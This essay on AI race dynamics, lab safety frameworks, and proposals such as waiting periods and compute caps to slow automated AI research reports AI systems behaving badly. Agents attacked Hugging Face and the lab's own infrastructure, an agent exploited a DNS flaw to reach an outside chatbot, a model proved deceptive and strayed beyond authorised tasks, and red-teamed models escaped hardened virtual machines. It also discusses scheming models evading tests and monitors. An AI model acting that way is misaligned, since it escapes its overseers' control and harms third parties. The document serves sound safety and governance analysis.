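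| Number of teams | Chance of disaster if no team knows any capability | If every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 80% | 83% |

The percentages depend entirely on the scale chosen for capability, so they aren't forecasts. Surprisingly, knowledge raises the risk, because teams that know the race is close cut corners. Halving enmity lowers the risk for two well-informed teams from 67% to 42%. A lab that sees its rival as a menace will therefore take more risk than one that sees it as a competent competitor.

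But the teams choose only once and never see how the others respond. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can change speed at any time while safety research advances at a steady rate. If the leading firm's AI gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that ends their profits for good. The firms race when the danger is low and pace themselves when it is high. In between, either outcome can sustain itself, as in the second table.

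Their formulas also show how dangerous racing would have to be before firms preferred to slow down. Suppose development at full speed raises a firm's profits by about 50% a year, a rival's development lowers them by 30%, and safety advances at half of full speed. Each firm's profits then grow by 20% a year if both race, and by 10% if both slow down to keep pace with safety. So the firms would prefer to slow down only if racing brought a risk of disaster of more than about 10% a year. Most people would probably want them to slow down at a much lower risk. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would keep pace with safety more readily if they also bore society's losses.

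Openness helps in this model, the opposite of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's result, because a firm can now react to what it sees. If firms can hide new capabilities until they deploy them, a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival responds, which makes pacing harder to sustain. Secret internal use therefore contributes to racing as well as helping firms escape scrutiny.

Trust also has a large effect. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) presents an earlier model in which a firm that stops can't restart, and each firm fears its rival may be a type that never stops. When trust is low enough, every equilibrium ends in disaster. When trust is high, two rational firms will almost certainly not race forever. In the middle range, faster detection can at first do harm, because each firm is tempted to wait to see the other stop first.

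Companies that are far behind may deserve particular attention because they could have little to lose. In a July 2026 experiment with human participants, falling behind led to unsafe development (*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, 2026). The result is consistent with this worry, although people in a laboratory game aren't executives with boards and regulators. An older model, *To regulate or not* (2019), makes safe development slower and more expensive but assumes that the risk falls on the developer who takes it. A real lab can pass much of the risk on to others, so it has a stronger incentive to develop unsafely than a developer in that model.

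### What pushes towards restraint

In principle, liability could correct the imbalance between private gain and public harm by making companies pay for the damage they cause. It works best for accidents that a company could afford. As the trillion-dollar example shows, a company's own loss stops growing once the damage exceeds its value, so liability adds the least incentive to prevent the worst accidents. Disclosure rules may help at a slightly earlier stage. Before OpenAI and Anthropic can sell shares to the public, they will have to describe their risks to investors (Fortune, 2026), and those might include existential risks. This forces the companies to state the danger, but investors who expect to profit may buy the shares anyway.

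In July 2026, more than 1,200 people at frontier AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They warned that automated research could push AI capabilities beyond anyone's ability to understand or control them, and that each company was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support international work on technical and political ways to deliberately slow automated AI research.

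The signatories included Amodei, Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, reproduces a count from the first evening that compares signatures with LinkedIn's staff numbers:

| Company | Signatures | Share of staff |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 9.8% |
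| OpenAI | 350 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 1.9% |

These are small shares, but the count came early and many of the signatories are senior. They asked for the option to slow down later and did not promise to slow down now, so people who disagree about the present danger could all sign, and signing didn't commit any company to anything. The letter is good evidence that many insiders are worried, but much weaker evidence that they would leave or refuse to work if their employer continued.

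Customers appear to have restrained automated research mainly by competing with it for chips. Demand is growing faster than supply, so customers aren't avoiding labs that move too fast.

Amodei thinks such pressures can create a "race to the top", in which one company adopts a responsible practice and the market pushes others to copy it. When candidates join Anthropic because of some practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few people do, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

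This is plausible for practices that outsiders can see and rivals can copy easily, such as publishing a safety report. It is less plausible for slowing down, because a company that copies a slowdown gives up some of what it is competing for. Recruits and customers also can't easily see how many automated researchers a lab runs. The evidence is mostly Amodei's own account of a strategy that helps justify his company's existence, although he admits that competition also drives a race to the bottom. He acknowledges, too, that the strategy works best for the company in the lead, but that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field.

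Several of these forces would probably weaken as the stakes rose. Employees have influence because labs can't easily replace them, and automated researchers would make replacing them easier. A race to the top that depends on recruitment would weaken for the same reason. Customers would matter less to a lab that expected its next model to be worth far more than this year's sales.

Fear of losing control is the main exception. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the Hugging Face attack was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and the company paused some of its training afterwards. In the same period, OpenAI's agents compromised its own research infrastructure, so the company bore part of the harm it had caused. Incidents like these move the labs towards the situation in the second table if they happen early enough and are frightening enough but not catastrophic.

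But automated research increases the potential rewards of racing as well as the fear of it. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, if it doubled the profit growth that firms could gain by racing, the danger would also have to double, from about 10% to about 20% a year in the example above, before they preferred to pace.

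## Have AI companies restrained themselves so far?

AI companies have restrained themselves a little. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped or delayed some of their most advanced work for between eleven days and about six weeks at a time, although no law required it. Most of these steps affected a training run or a release, while automated research continued. The main exception, which Anthropic describes as an experiment, is its 14-day wait before a new model may work on capabilities research.

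The labs' written promises are weaker than this record. No frontier lab has made an unconditional promise to stop if AI begins to run its research. Anthropic's promise came closest, but the company dropped it in February 2026.

### What the companies have promised

In a safety framework, a company lists the abilities that would make a model dangerous and the precautions it will take once a model has them. The company itself writes the framework, judges whether a model has those abilities, and can revise it later.

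Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, sets a threshold for automated AI research that the company can reach in two ways. The first is for its models to become able to replace all its research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second is for AI capabilities to start improving at twice the rate Anthropic would expect without much help from AI, and at twice the fastest sustained rate it saw before AI contributed much. For the second, automation must also plausibly explain a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to bring even more acceleration.

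Doubling the pace of progress is a higher threshold than it may sound. In Anthropic's example, compute and algorithmic efficiency each normally grow threefold in a year, for a combined ninefold gain. At twice that pace, one year would bring two years of progress, an 81-fold gain.

The table compares this policy with OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 and the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it would revise its framework.

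| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Trigger** | AI could replace all research staff, or progress doubles, plausibly because of automation | "High": AI helps each researcher as much as a strong mid-career engineer would. "Critical": a superhuman AI research scientist, or several months at five times the 2024 pace | AI has substantially accelerated AI progress, or could do the work of any Google team improving AI at similar cost |
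| **Response** | Security research, logs of all critical AI development, alignment tests, outside review of risk reports | High: stronger security. Critical: halt development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | Stronger protection of model weights, and a safety review before release or large-scale internal use |
| **Who decides** | The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer | OpenAI's leaders, advised by an internal group and overseen by a board committee | Google's internal governance councils |
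| **Escape clause** | Anthropic promises to delay only if it is well ahead or its close rivals are all careful | OpenAI may relax its requirements if a rival releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards | Google's adoption may depend on what other companies do |

OpenAI has the strictest response, but it would come very late. One route to its Critical threshold requires progress at five times the 2024 rate for several months, so a lab moving at four times that rate would still fall short. Six months at five times the 2024 rate would produce two and a half years of progress at the old pace. The other route, a superhuman research scientist, might come sooner, but OpenAI would have to recognise it. Anthropic's threshold comes earlier and can rest on what the company expects, but reaching it doesn't oblige Anthropic to stop.

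Executives make the main decisions at all three companies. Boards have some power, at least at OpenAI. Zico Kolter, who chairs the board's safety committee, testified in *Musk v. Altman* that the committee had twice formally asked to delay a model, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that monitors OpenAI's restructuring. At Anthropic, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors, must approve a risk report if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the risks rivals already pose.

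Other labs have promised less about automated research. In its February 2025 framework, Meta promised to stop developing a model that reached a critical level of risk, but only for cyberattacks and chemical or biological weapons. xAI's August 2025 framework covered loss of control, partly through a test of how often a model lies, but set no threshold for automated research. DeepSeek, Alibaba and other Chinese companies signed voluntary safety commitments in December 2024. These cover areas such as testing, security and transparency, but don't set a point at which a company would stop automating its research.

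Legal duties have added some documentation. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets out how the company complies with Californian and European law. It covers models that OpenAI has released, but internal use only in cases where a model might circumvent oversight. This leaves a large gap, because much of the risk from automated research arises before release.

### How Anthropic's promise changed

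Anthropic originally promised to pause training if its safety procedures couldn't keep up. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the old policy, which said the company's system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" in that case. The 2024 revision kept a commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. In March 2025 Anthropic added a lower threshold for models that could fully automate entry-level research work, as well as one for dramatic acceleration.

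Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its policy removed the general promise to pause. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old policy tied each level of capability to the precautions that would keep risk acceptable. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says it can't commit to following those recommendations on its own. The current policy also has no equivalent of the old entry-level threshold, although Anthropic suggests that earlier thresholds might be sensible.

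Anthropic says it eased its safety restrictions because of competition. It argues that if a careful company stopped alone, careless ones would set the pace, and the careful company could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. One executive said it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" while competitors were "blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

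Critics saw the change as a broken promise. In a LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one commenter recalled that Anthropic's staff had never described the old commitment as conditional on what rivals did. Mowshowitz points out in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Holden Karnofsky, who argued for the change inside Anthropic, didn't work there when the company made the commitments.

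Anthropic's argument about what would make the world safer may be right, but dropping its unconditional promise gives rivals and regulators good reason to trust its remaining promises less. Such a promise is useful because it holds when competition makes it hard to keep, and Anthropic acknowledges that it dropped this one before the situation it feared had arisen.

Anthropic still promises to delay development in two cases. The first is when it has, or will soon have, a model that crosses the research threshold, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It would then delay as needed. The second is when every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures and Anthropic's are worse. Neither promise covers a close race in which one competitor is careless. The frontier labs are usually only a few months apart, so Anthropic could easily face such a race.

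Anthropic's later revisions in 2026 strengthened some commitments and weakened others. In April it added that it might pause even outside these two cases, and gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. In July it began to require public notice of redactions, but it also stopped requiring that all regular staff see the fully unredacted risk reports, and now requires this for at least 200 employees.

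The July revision also narrowed the research threshold. If AI made progress much faster than it would be without AI, but other obstacles kept the overall pace steady, Anthropic would no longer count the threshold as crossed. The change is defensible, because such a trend might never become an intelligence explosion, but it still shows how much freedom a company has when it can redefine a limit it is approaching.

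### Anthropic reaches its threshold

On 10 November 2026 Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares three versions of the prospectus for the company's planned share sale. In October Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. A week later it added that this had already happened. In the third version it based its conclusion that it had met the threshold on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models.

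Anthropic had come close earlier. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the company might already have crossed the line by 15 July. Zinner reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private version. Most of the researchers involved, at both METR and Anthropic, leaned towards thinking the company hadn't yet crossed the line. METR also agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low.

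Under its policy, Anthropic should now carry out ambitious security projects, keep central logs of critical AI development and have AI search them for suspicious behaviour by people or models. It should also test Claude's alignment systematically by examining the model's internals. None of these measures requires Anthropic to slow its automated research. Even outside review of heavily redacted risk reports becomes compulsory only once a particular model crosses the threshold, and Anthropic said in November that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not crossed it.

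*Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), from the Swedish site Techkoll, reports that the Future of Life Institute and its chair, Max Tegmark, condemned Anthropic for racing towards AI that can build itself. Anthropic slowed some work later that month, but its policy had not required it to, so there is little reason to expect the threshold to restrain the company.

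### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI's first, small pause of the summer involved a model designed to work on one task for a long time. Some staff had access to the model, and it failed in ways its tests had not covered. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published on 20 July, reports that the company withdrew access, built new tests from the failures and improved its monitoring, then restored limited access.

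The agents' attack on Hugging Face brought a much larger response. OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access, then let work resume piece by piece under new security rules. On 18 August, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned run remained on hold while it gathered evidence from smaller ones.

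A second cause was early evidence that Astra, then unreleased, might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. The *Preparedness Framework* calls for development to halt at that level until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI applied its strictest security rules to Astra, let work that met them continue, and kept many other workloads paused. It didn't clearly break its promise, because it had concluded only that Astra *might* be Critical. But its response suggests that in practice a Critical finding would lead to tighter controls more than to a general halt.

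OpenAI reported "great cost and delays to frontier research". Its new monitoring alone uses extra computing power equal to roughly 20% of the inference it monitors. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* points out that OpenAI is absorbing this cost as it prepares to go public.

There is little sign that automated research as a whole slowed. In one group of workloads, other models soon took up most of the computing power that Astra-class models lost, and the number of experiments per researcher at OpenAI reached a record in August. Agents can keep working with older models during a pause in one kind of training on the newest ones.

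The next pause lasted from 20 September to 1 October. During a training task that involved searching for information, an agent found a flaw in the settings for DNS, the system that matches internet names to addresses, and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that OpenAI's monitors caught the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but OpenAI took about two and a half hours to stop the task. In August, OpenAI had said that staff should pause a task if they couldn't rule out a likely breach of a critical security boundary within 30 minutes.

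OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for eleven days while it investigated and added two independent barriers. This stop was broader than the August one and must have delayed some research on new models. OpenAI hasn't published how much work it lost, and it didn't announce any stop to the agents that staff were already using for everyday research.

During the same pause, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) that the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. It was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks people had authorised. A company that gives up a release loses revenue and attention, so this is good evidence that a bad test result can change a commercial plan. It's much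 weaker evidence of restraint in research, which can continue without a release. A later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November (Mowshowitz, *AI #195*).

OpenAI also began to set conditions for future training. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, a full argument from evidence like those used in aviation and nuclear power, but OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star". By late October it was resuming frontier training in environments cut off from the internet. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports that the company had its strongest models attack these environments, and they found new paths to the internet and ways to escape hardened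 virtual machines. It's reassuring that OpenAI ran these tests, although the results show that the environments still had weaknesses.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, divides a model's life into research, internal use and public release, with a safety review before each new stage. Research models stay in isolation. A model that staff use for ordinary work may have access to the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code, so OpenAI regards the move to internal use as a major change in risk. Before that move, OpenAI tests the model's alignment and how easily people can monitor it, partly by replaying records of real coding work. OpenAI also built a central control system that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds, even if the researcher's own program has no way to stop it.

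OpenAI's review of models before internal use could affect automated research more than either pause, because if a model fails, staff can't start using it for everyday work on its successor. The review resembles a waiting period with no fixed length. But OpenAI decides what counts as passing, and outsiders may not learn the results until the model is released, and perhaps not even then. Any employee can propose that OpenAI disclose a safety incident, but an internal safety group settles disagreements about whether to publish.

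### Anthropic's delays

On 30 November, Amodei announced Anthropic's most important steps, including a delay of at least six weeks, from November to January, in pretraining its next model. The delay was mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that no incident prompted it. He calls the delay very substantial in a race where American frontier labs are rarely more than a few months apart. That description is reasonable, since six weeks is half of a three-month lead.

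The effect on AI progress is probably far smaller. Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project estimate that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, though they think their model slightly underestimates the effect. The difference makes sense because Anthropic's other research continues. During the six weeks, people and agents can keep finding better algorithms, which the next model can use when its training starts. The chips may also be useful for experiments or post-training existing models.

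Anthropic will wait 14 days after developing each new frontier model before using it for capabilities research. Staff can still use the previous model during the wait, so research continues with slightly weaker AI. Lifland's group estimates that if Anthropic kept this up throughout the period of rapid automation, it would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Both figures are medians from a model with very uncertain inputs.

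An example with invented numbers shows why the delay grows. Suppose better models double the pace of research every six months. A lab whose research models are always 14 days behind would work about 5% more slowly and lose around 19 days over a year. If the pace doubled every two months, the same wait would slow research by about 15%. So the wait slows research most when acceleration is strongest, and has little effect if AI isn't speeding up research much.

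This makes the shorter delay the more important of the two, if it lasts. Anthropic can end the experiment at any time, and the benefit also depends on what counts as a new frontier model. A lab could improve a model gradually through post-training and apply the wait only to major versions. When Lifland's group modelled the longer waits that Amodei wants in law, it generously assumed that the waits would cover every incremental improvement.

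Amodei also announced that Anthropic had paused general releases of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. Outsiders can check this more easily than the other steps, because they would notice a release. But it's the step least likely to slow automated research, since Anthropic can keep using an unreleased model internally.

The pretraining delay is much harder to check. One reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic might have finished one set of training runs and moved the compute to post-training, as it would have done anyway. Another reader thought somebody would blow the whistle if the company used the announcement as cover for racing ahead. That is plausible, because Anthropic's policy protects staff who report violations and bars agreements that would stop them from raising safety concerns publicly. But a whistleblower could more easily expose a lie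 than prove that a real delay made little difference.

Anthropic hasn't yet said how it would decide to slow down again. In its October roadmap, the company promises a policy framework on the pace of AI development by January 15, 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). Anthropic also accepts in the roadmap that rules against deploying dangerous models may need an added element to address the speed of research. The roadmap's goals aren't hard commitments, though, and Anthropic has said it will grade its own progress towards them.

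### Evaluators inside the labs

Embedded evaluators are outside assessors who work inside a lab with access like an employee's. They could answer some questions that announcements leave open. In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to having them, and they had begun work by late November. Sam Altman made a similar pledge for OpenAI on 12 September.

METR's reviews of Anthropic show what close access can achieve. METR saw private data and published its disagreement with part of the company's public account of its acceleration. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR could disclose that it had done so and say whether the redactions mattered to METR's conclusions. Readers therefore know that the public evidence is incomplete, but they still have to trust METR's judgement about much of it.

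OpenAI signed agreements on 16 November with four organisations, which *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names as Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each can see some of the resources that OpenAI's own researchers use, such as unfinished versions of models, training data and monitoring records, if its assessment needs them.

Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Apollo will put six people inside OpenAI for four months. They will examine whether training rewarded models for working against their developers, and whether OpenAI would detect models doing so. METR will look for misalignment in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures that the company's own monitors may have missed. Goodfire will study models' internal workings, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, which Mowshowitz thinks looks a lot like contract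 work.

OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence from what it publishes, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish something it learned only from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI chose good partners but hasn't met Altman's pledge, because access that depends on what an agreed project needs isn't like an employee's. An employee can notice something odd in a meeting and follow it up the next day, while an assessor with a fixed assignment may never hear of it. Mowshowitz hopes the pilot will lead to broader access.

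What evaluators assess matters as much as the access they get. Evaluators at OpenAI will mostly study whether its models behave well and whether its monitoring works, so they could find a dangerous model. But they may not be able to tell the public how fast automated research is moving, or whether a pause slowed it. METR's work at Anthropic did address speed.

### Willingness or publicity?

Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, called the August pause a positive sign. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), she argued that pacing means giving a lab enough time to meet a reasonable safety standard and does not require a fixed delay. OpenAI did fairly well by that measure in the autumn, when it stopped work after finding a fault, fixed the fault and shelved a model that had failed its tests.

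The companies could have been truly willing to restrain themselves even if their motives were mixed. OpenAI had strong commercial and legal reasons to stop its agents from attacking anyone else, and Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public. Both companies still accepted delays that their competitors could exploit. One commenter on the Anthropic announcement reads Amodei's essay as committing a significant number of researchers to move from capabilities to safety. If that move lasts, it could set the company back more than the pretraining delay.

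The sceptics' best evidence is that the companies gave up little. Lifland's group calls Anthropic's measures a step in the right direction but wants AI research paused as soon as possible. Andrew Freedman of the safety group Fathom thought OpenAI's August effort looked genuine, but said its duration would depend on market pressure and on how hard alignment is to verify. Several senior safety staff had also recently left OpenAI, including Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems. They may have left for many reasons, but their departure weakens the internal judgement that the company relies on.

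The commenter who noted that researchers had moved to safety work also defends small steps. Suppose Anthropic thinks things have an 80% chance of going well if it builds advanced AI first, and a 60% chance if a rival does. By that estimate, stopping alone would make a good outcome less likely, so the company should slow down only as far as it can without losing its place. However, every lab can make the same argument about itself.

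Publicity alone doesn't explain all of these steps well. OpenAI stopped training because its containment had failed, and it disclosed embarrassing details, including how long it took to stop the September task. Publicity better explains Anthropic's steps, since it acted without an incident and its chief executive announced several measures at once in an essay. But the waiting period would still have a real effect if Anthropic kept to it.

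The evidence suggests that AI companies will accept delays of weeks, but it doesn't yet show that one would give up the lead. OpenAI had already lost several weeks to its own safety problems when Anthropic announced its delay, so Anthropic risked less than it would have a few months earlier. A harder test would come if a rival released a much stronger model during the 14 days, or if Anthropic's security still wasn't good enough in January.

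## What kind of limit would slow automated AI research?

A cap on the compute that a lab may use for research would probably slow automated AI research even if most progress comes from better algorithms, and so would a waiting period before a new model may help build later ones. A limit on how well models predict text would do less, because labs could keep improving models in other ways. A rule that labs must first show that a new model is safe could work better than any of these, but nobody yet has a reliable way to show it.

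| Limit | What someone has to measure | How it slows the loop | Easiest way around it | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days | How old a model is, and what work it does | Labs do research with older, weaker models | Improve a model in steps too small to count | About 2 months to full automation of AI research |
| Research compute capped at 15% | What each chip is doing | Fewer experiments and fewer AI workers | Label research as something else | About a year to an intelligence explosion |
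| Safety case before each step | The risk a lab is running | Labs stop when they can't show that the risk is low | Win over the assessors | Depends on the evidence |
| Perplexity limit | How well a model predicts text | Labs can't use better pretraining | Improve models through reinforcement learning | Halves the pace at most |
| Key decisions reserved for people | Who decided, and on what grounds | Research waits for people | Approve without understanding | As long as people take |

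The delays are rough estimates. The first two don't show that caps work better than waiting periods, because a 15% cap is a much stricter limit than a 90-day wait.

### Waiting periods

Amodei wants a law that sets a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, which a qualified agency could lengthen substantially. During that time, a lab couldn't use a frontier model "with significantly greater capabilities" to improve future frontier models. It could keep doing research with its previous model, as Anthropic does in its 14-day trial.

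An example with invented numbers shows why the delay grows. Suppose each new model takes 12 months of work at the starting pace, and each model doubles the pace of research once the lab starts using it. The first model takes 12 months, the second 6, the third 3, and so on.

With a three-month wait, the lab continues at the old pace for three months after the first model is ready, which completes a quarter of the work on the second. It then uses the first model to do the remaining nine months' worth of work in four and a half months. The second model takes 7.5 months instead of 6.

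| Model | Month it is ready without a wait | Month it is ready with a three-month wait | Delay in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| Second | 18 | 19.5 | 1.5 |
| Third | 21 | 24 | 3 |
| Fourth | 22.5 | 27 | 4.5 |
| Fifth | 23.25 | 28.5 | 5.25 |

By the time the fifth model is ready, the lab has spent 10.5 months waiting, but it has lost only about five months because the older models kept working. Without the wait, the number of models in the equations becomes infinite by month 24. The 90-day wait makes that impossible because each trip around the feedback loop takes at least that long, which allows at most four trips a year.

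The delay also grows in the AI Futures Project's modelling. Lifland estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would postpone full automation of AI research by about 2 months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work, which comes later, by 3.5 to 5 months. These are medians with wide ranges, and they rest on the generous assumptions that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. Lifland thinks the wait would help but should be longer.

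AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published soon after the open letter in July, suggested that labs wait nine months before using a new model for research. The group points out that a wait also delays the point at which a model capable of sabotaging research starts working on its successor. Labs would probably release models to the public before using them for research, so outsiders would learn sooner what the models could do. If the feedback loop is weak, the rule would do little to slow progress, so people who doubt that AI will speed up research much have less reason to oppose it.

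The phrase "significantly greater capabilities" is the weak point, because a lab could argue that no single improvement was significant. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) describes a stricter version, which lets a lab do research only with AI at most as capable as the AI it had trained a set number of months earlier. A lab then gains nothing by improving in small steps, but someone has to measure capability, and a lab might train its models to do badly on the test. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably catch this, for example by training the model further on research tasks to see what it can really do.

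Auditors would also have to judge which of a model's activities count as AI research. If the wait applied only to the lab that made the model, another company could buy access and start using the model for AI research on the day of release.

### Caps on research compute

A compute cap limits the share of computing power that a lab may use to make models more capable. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) describe an example lab that uses 64% of its compute this way and 19% to serve customers. Under a cap of about 20%, customers would get 51%, and safety research would also get more. Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion by about a year. They doubt that a year would be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use that time to set up something more durable.

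Each lab would log every job on its chips, convert the hours on different chips into a common unit, and sort the jobs into capabilities work and everything else. Capabilities work includes experiments, training, preparing data and running the AI agents that help with any of these. Research that helps both safety and capabilities also counts, so labs couldn't exempt capabilities research on the grounds that it helps safety, but many borderline cases would remain.

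A simple formula gives a sense of how much a cap would slow research. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which software progress depends on research labour, $L$, and research compute, $C$:

$$\text{progress} \propto L^{0.55} \times C^{0.45}$$

A cap on research compute would slow a lab more as the lab automated more of its work. If a lab cut its research compute from 64% of the total to 15% and its labour stayed the same, progress would fall to about 52% of its former pace. But AI workers run on the same chips. If they did all the research and their number fell in proportion to the compute, progress would fall to about 23% of its former pace.

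The effect would also wear off, because a cap on research's share of compute still lets the amount grow as the lab's total compute grows. A lab whose total compute tripled every year would regain the research compute it had before the cap in about 16 months.

Tadepalli attributes much of Anthropic's recent acceleration to growth in research compute and less than half to AI itself, whereas METR estimates that AI accounts for 80%. If he is right, limits on research compute look more promising, but his argument assumes that research compute did grow.

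A lab could get around a cap by moving research into categories it doesn't cover. It might train on the answers its models give to customers, or pay another company to generate training data and buy the results. The AI Futures Project would ban both. A lab might also present capabilities research as safety research. To discourage this, the group would make labs publish the code and results of work done with compute reserved for safety, so a lab that cheated would be funding research its rivals got free. But labs might then keep their best methods out of safety experiments, which would make the results less relevant to their real models.

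Hidden chips are a problem for nearly every limit. Lifland (2026) points out in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that a lab could break a waiting period as easily as a cap by doing the forbidden work on unmonitored compute. Both limits therefore need a trustworthy account of what a lab's chips are doing. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), the website for the cap proposal, lists possible attacks. Dean and Larsen concede that the basic log wouldn't withstand a determined lab, but they think stronger auditing could keep the error to about 6%.

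How a lab uses the freed chips may matter as much as the delay. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) presents an economic model in which a lab can take extra compute for safety research from its customers or from capabilities research. Only the second choice delays new capabilities. In the model, if development at full speed has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe, taking compute from customers and using it early for safety research lowers that chance to 51%. The best rule Gan tested that also cuts capabilities research lowers it by less than one additional percentage point.

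That result challenges anyone who values delay for its own sake, but it depends on safety compute turning into safety knowledge at the rate the model assumes. If Bowkis and colleagues are right that automated safety research can be wrong in ways people don't notice, people will need time to check it, and extra chips can't provide that time.

### Limits that depend on safety

Caps and waiting periods slow safe research as much as dangerous research. A safety-based limit would stop a lab only when it couldn't show that the next step was safe enough. Amodei favours a version in which the government could block a release, a training run or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk.

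The AI Futures Project's summer paper described a fuller version, which it called the best system if governments could run it well. Several outside assessors would work inside each lab and estimate the risk it would create over a coming period, and the government would set a ceiling on that risk, such as a 1% chance per month of irreversible AI takeover. That example is extremely high, because if three labs each ran a 1% risk every month, the combined chance of takeover would reach about 40% in 17 months. The group chose the figure because it thought the United States might not be able to get the risk much lower on its own while staying ahead of China.

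The case for a risk ceiling is strong in principle. A cap on research compute mostly delays progress early, while models are still fairly weak, but delay is more useful later, when the danger is greater and AI can do more of the safety research. A risk ceiling also gives labs a reason to take precautions other than slowing down. If a lab caught a model trying to pass its own aims to its successor, slowing down would help a little, but withdrawing the model would help much more. A lab would also have reason to choose a safer design that cost ten times as much to run, since otherwise it might have to stop.

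The risk is hard to measure. *AI companies are unlikely to make high assurance safety cases*, a forum post, argues that reaching 80% confidence that a model isn't scheming (secretly working against its developers) may be much easier than reaching high confidence. In one calculation, even a lab that has already made optimistic assumptions needs evidence 13 times as likely to appear if its model is safe as if it is dangerous to bring the risk down to 0.25%. It is hard to think of a test that would provide such evidence, because a scheming model would try to pass it.

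Assessors would also face pressure from companies with billions of dollars at stake, and a hostile government could use their judgements to punish a company it disliked. A cap leaves less room for favouritism because it is the same for every company. Lifland and his colleagues prefer caps, and say that basing the pace on safety cases is "not the right way to pace right now". This seems right while assessors can't reliably quantify the risk. A government could still use a safety review to stop an obviously dangerous model, and use a cap or a waiting period for models that nobody knows how to judge.

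### Limits on capability

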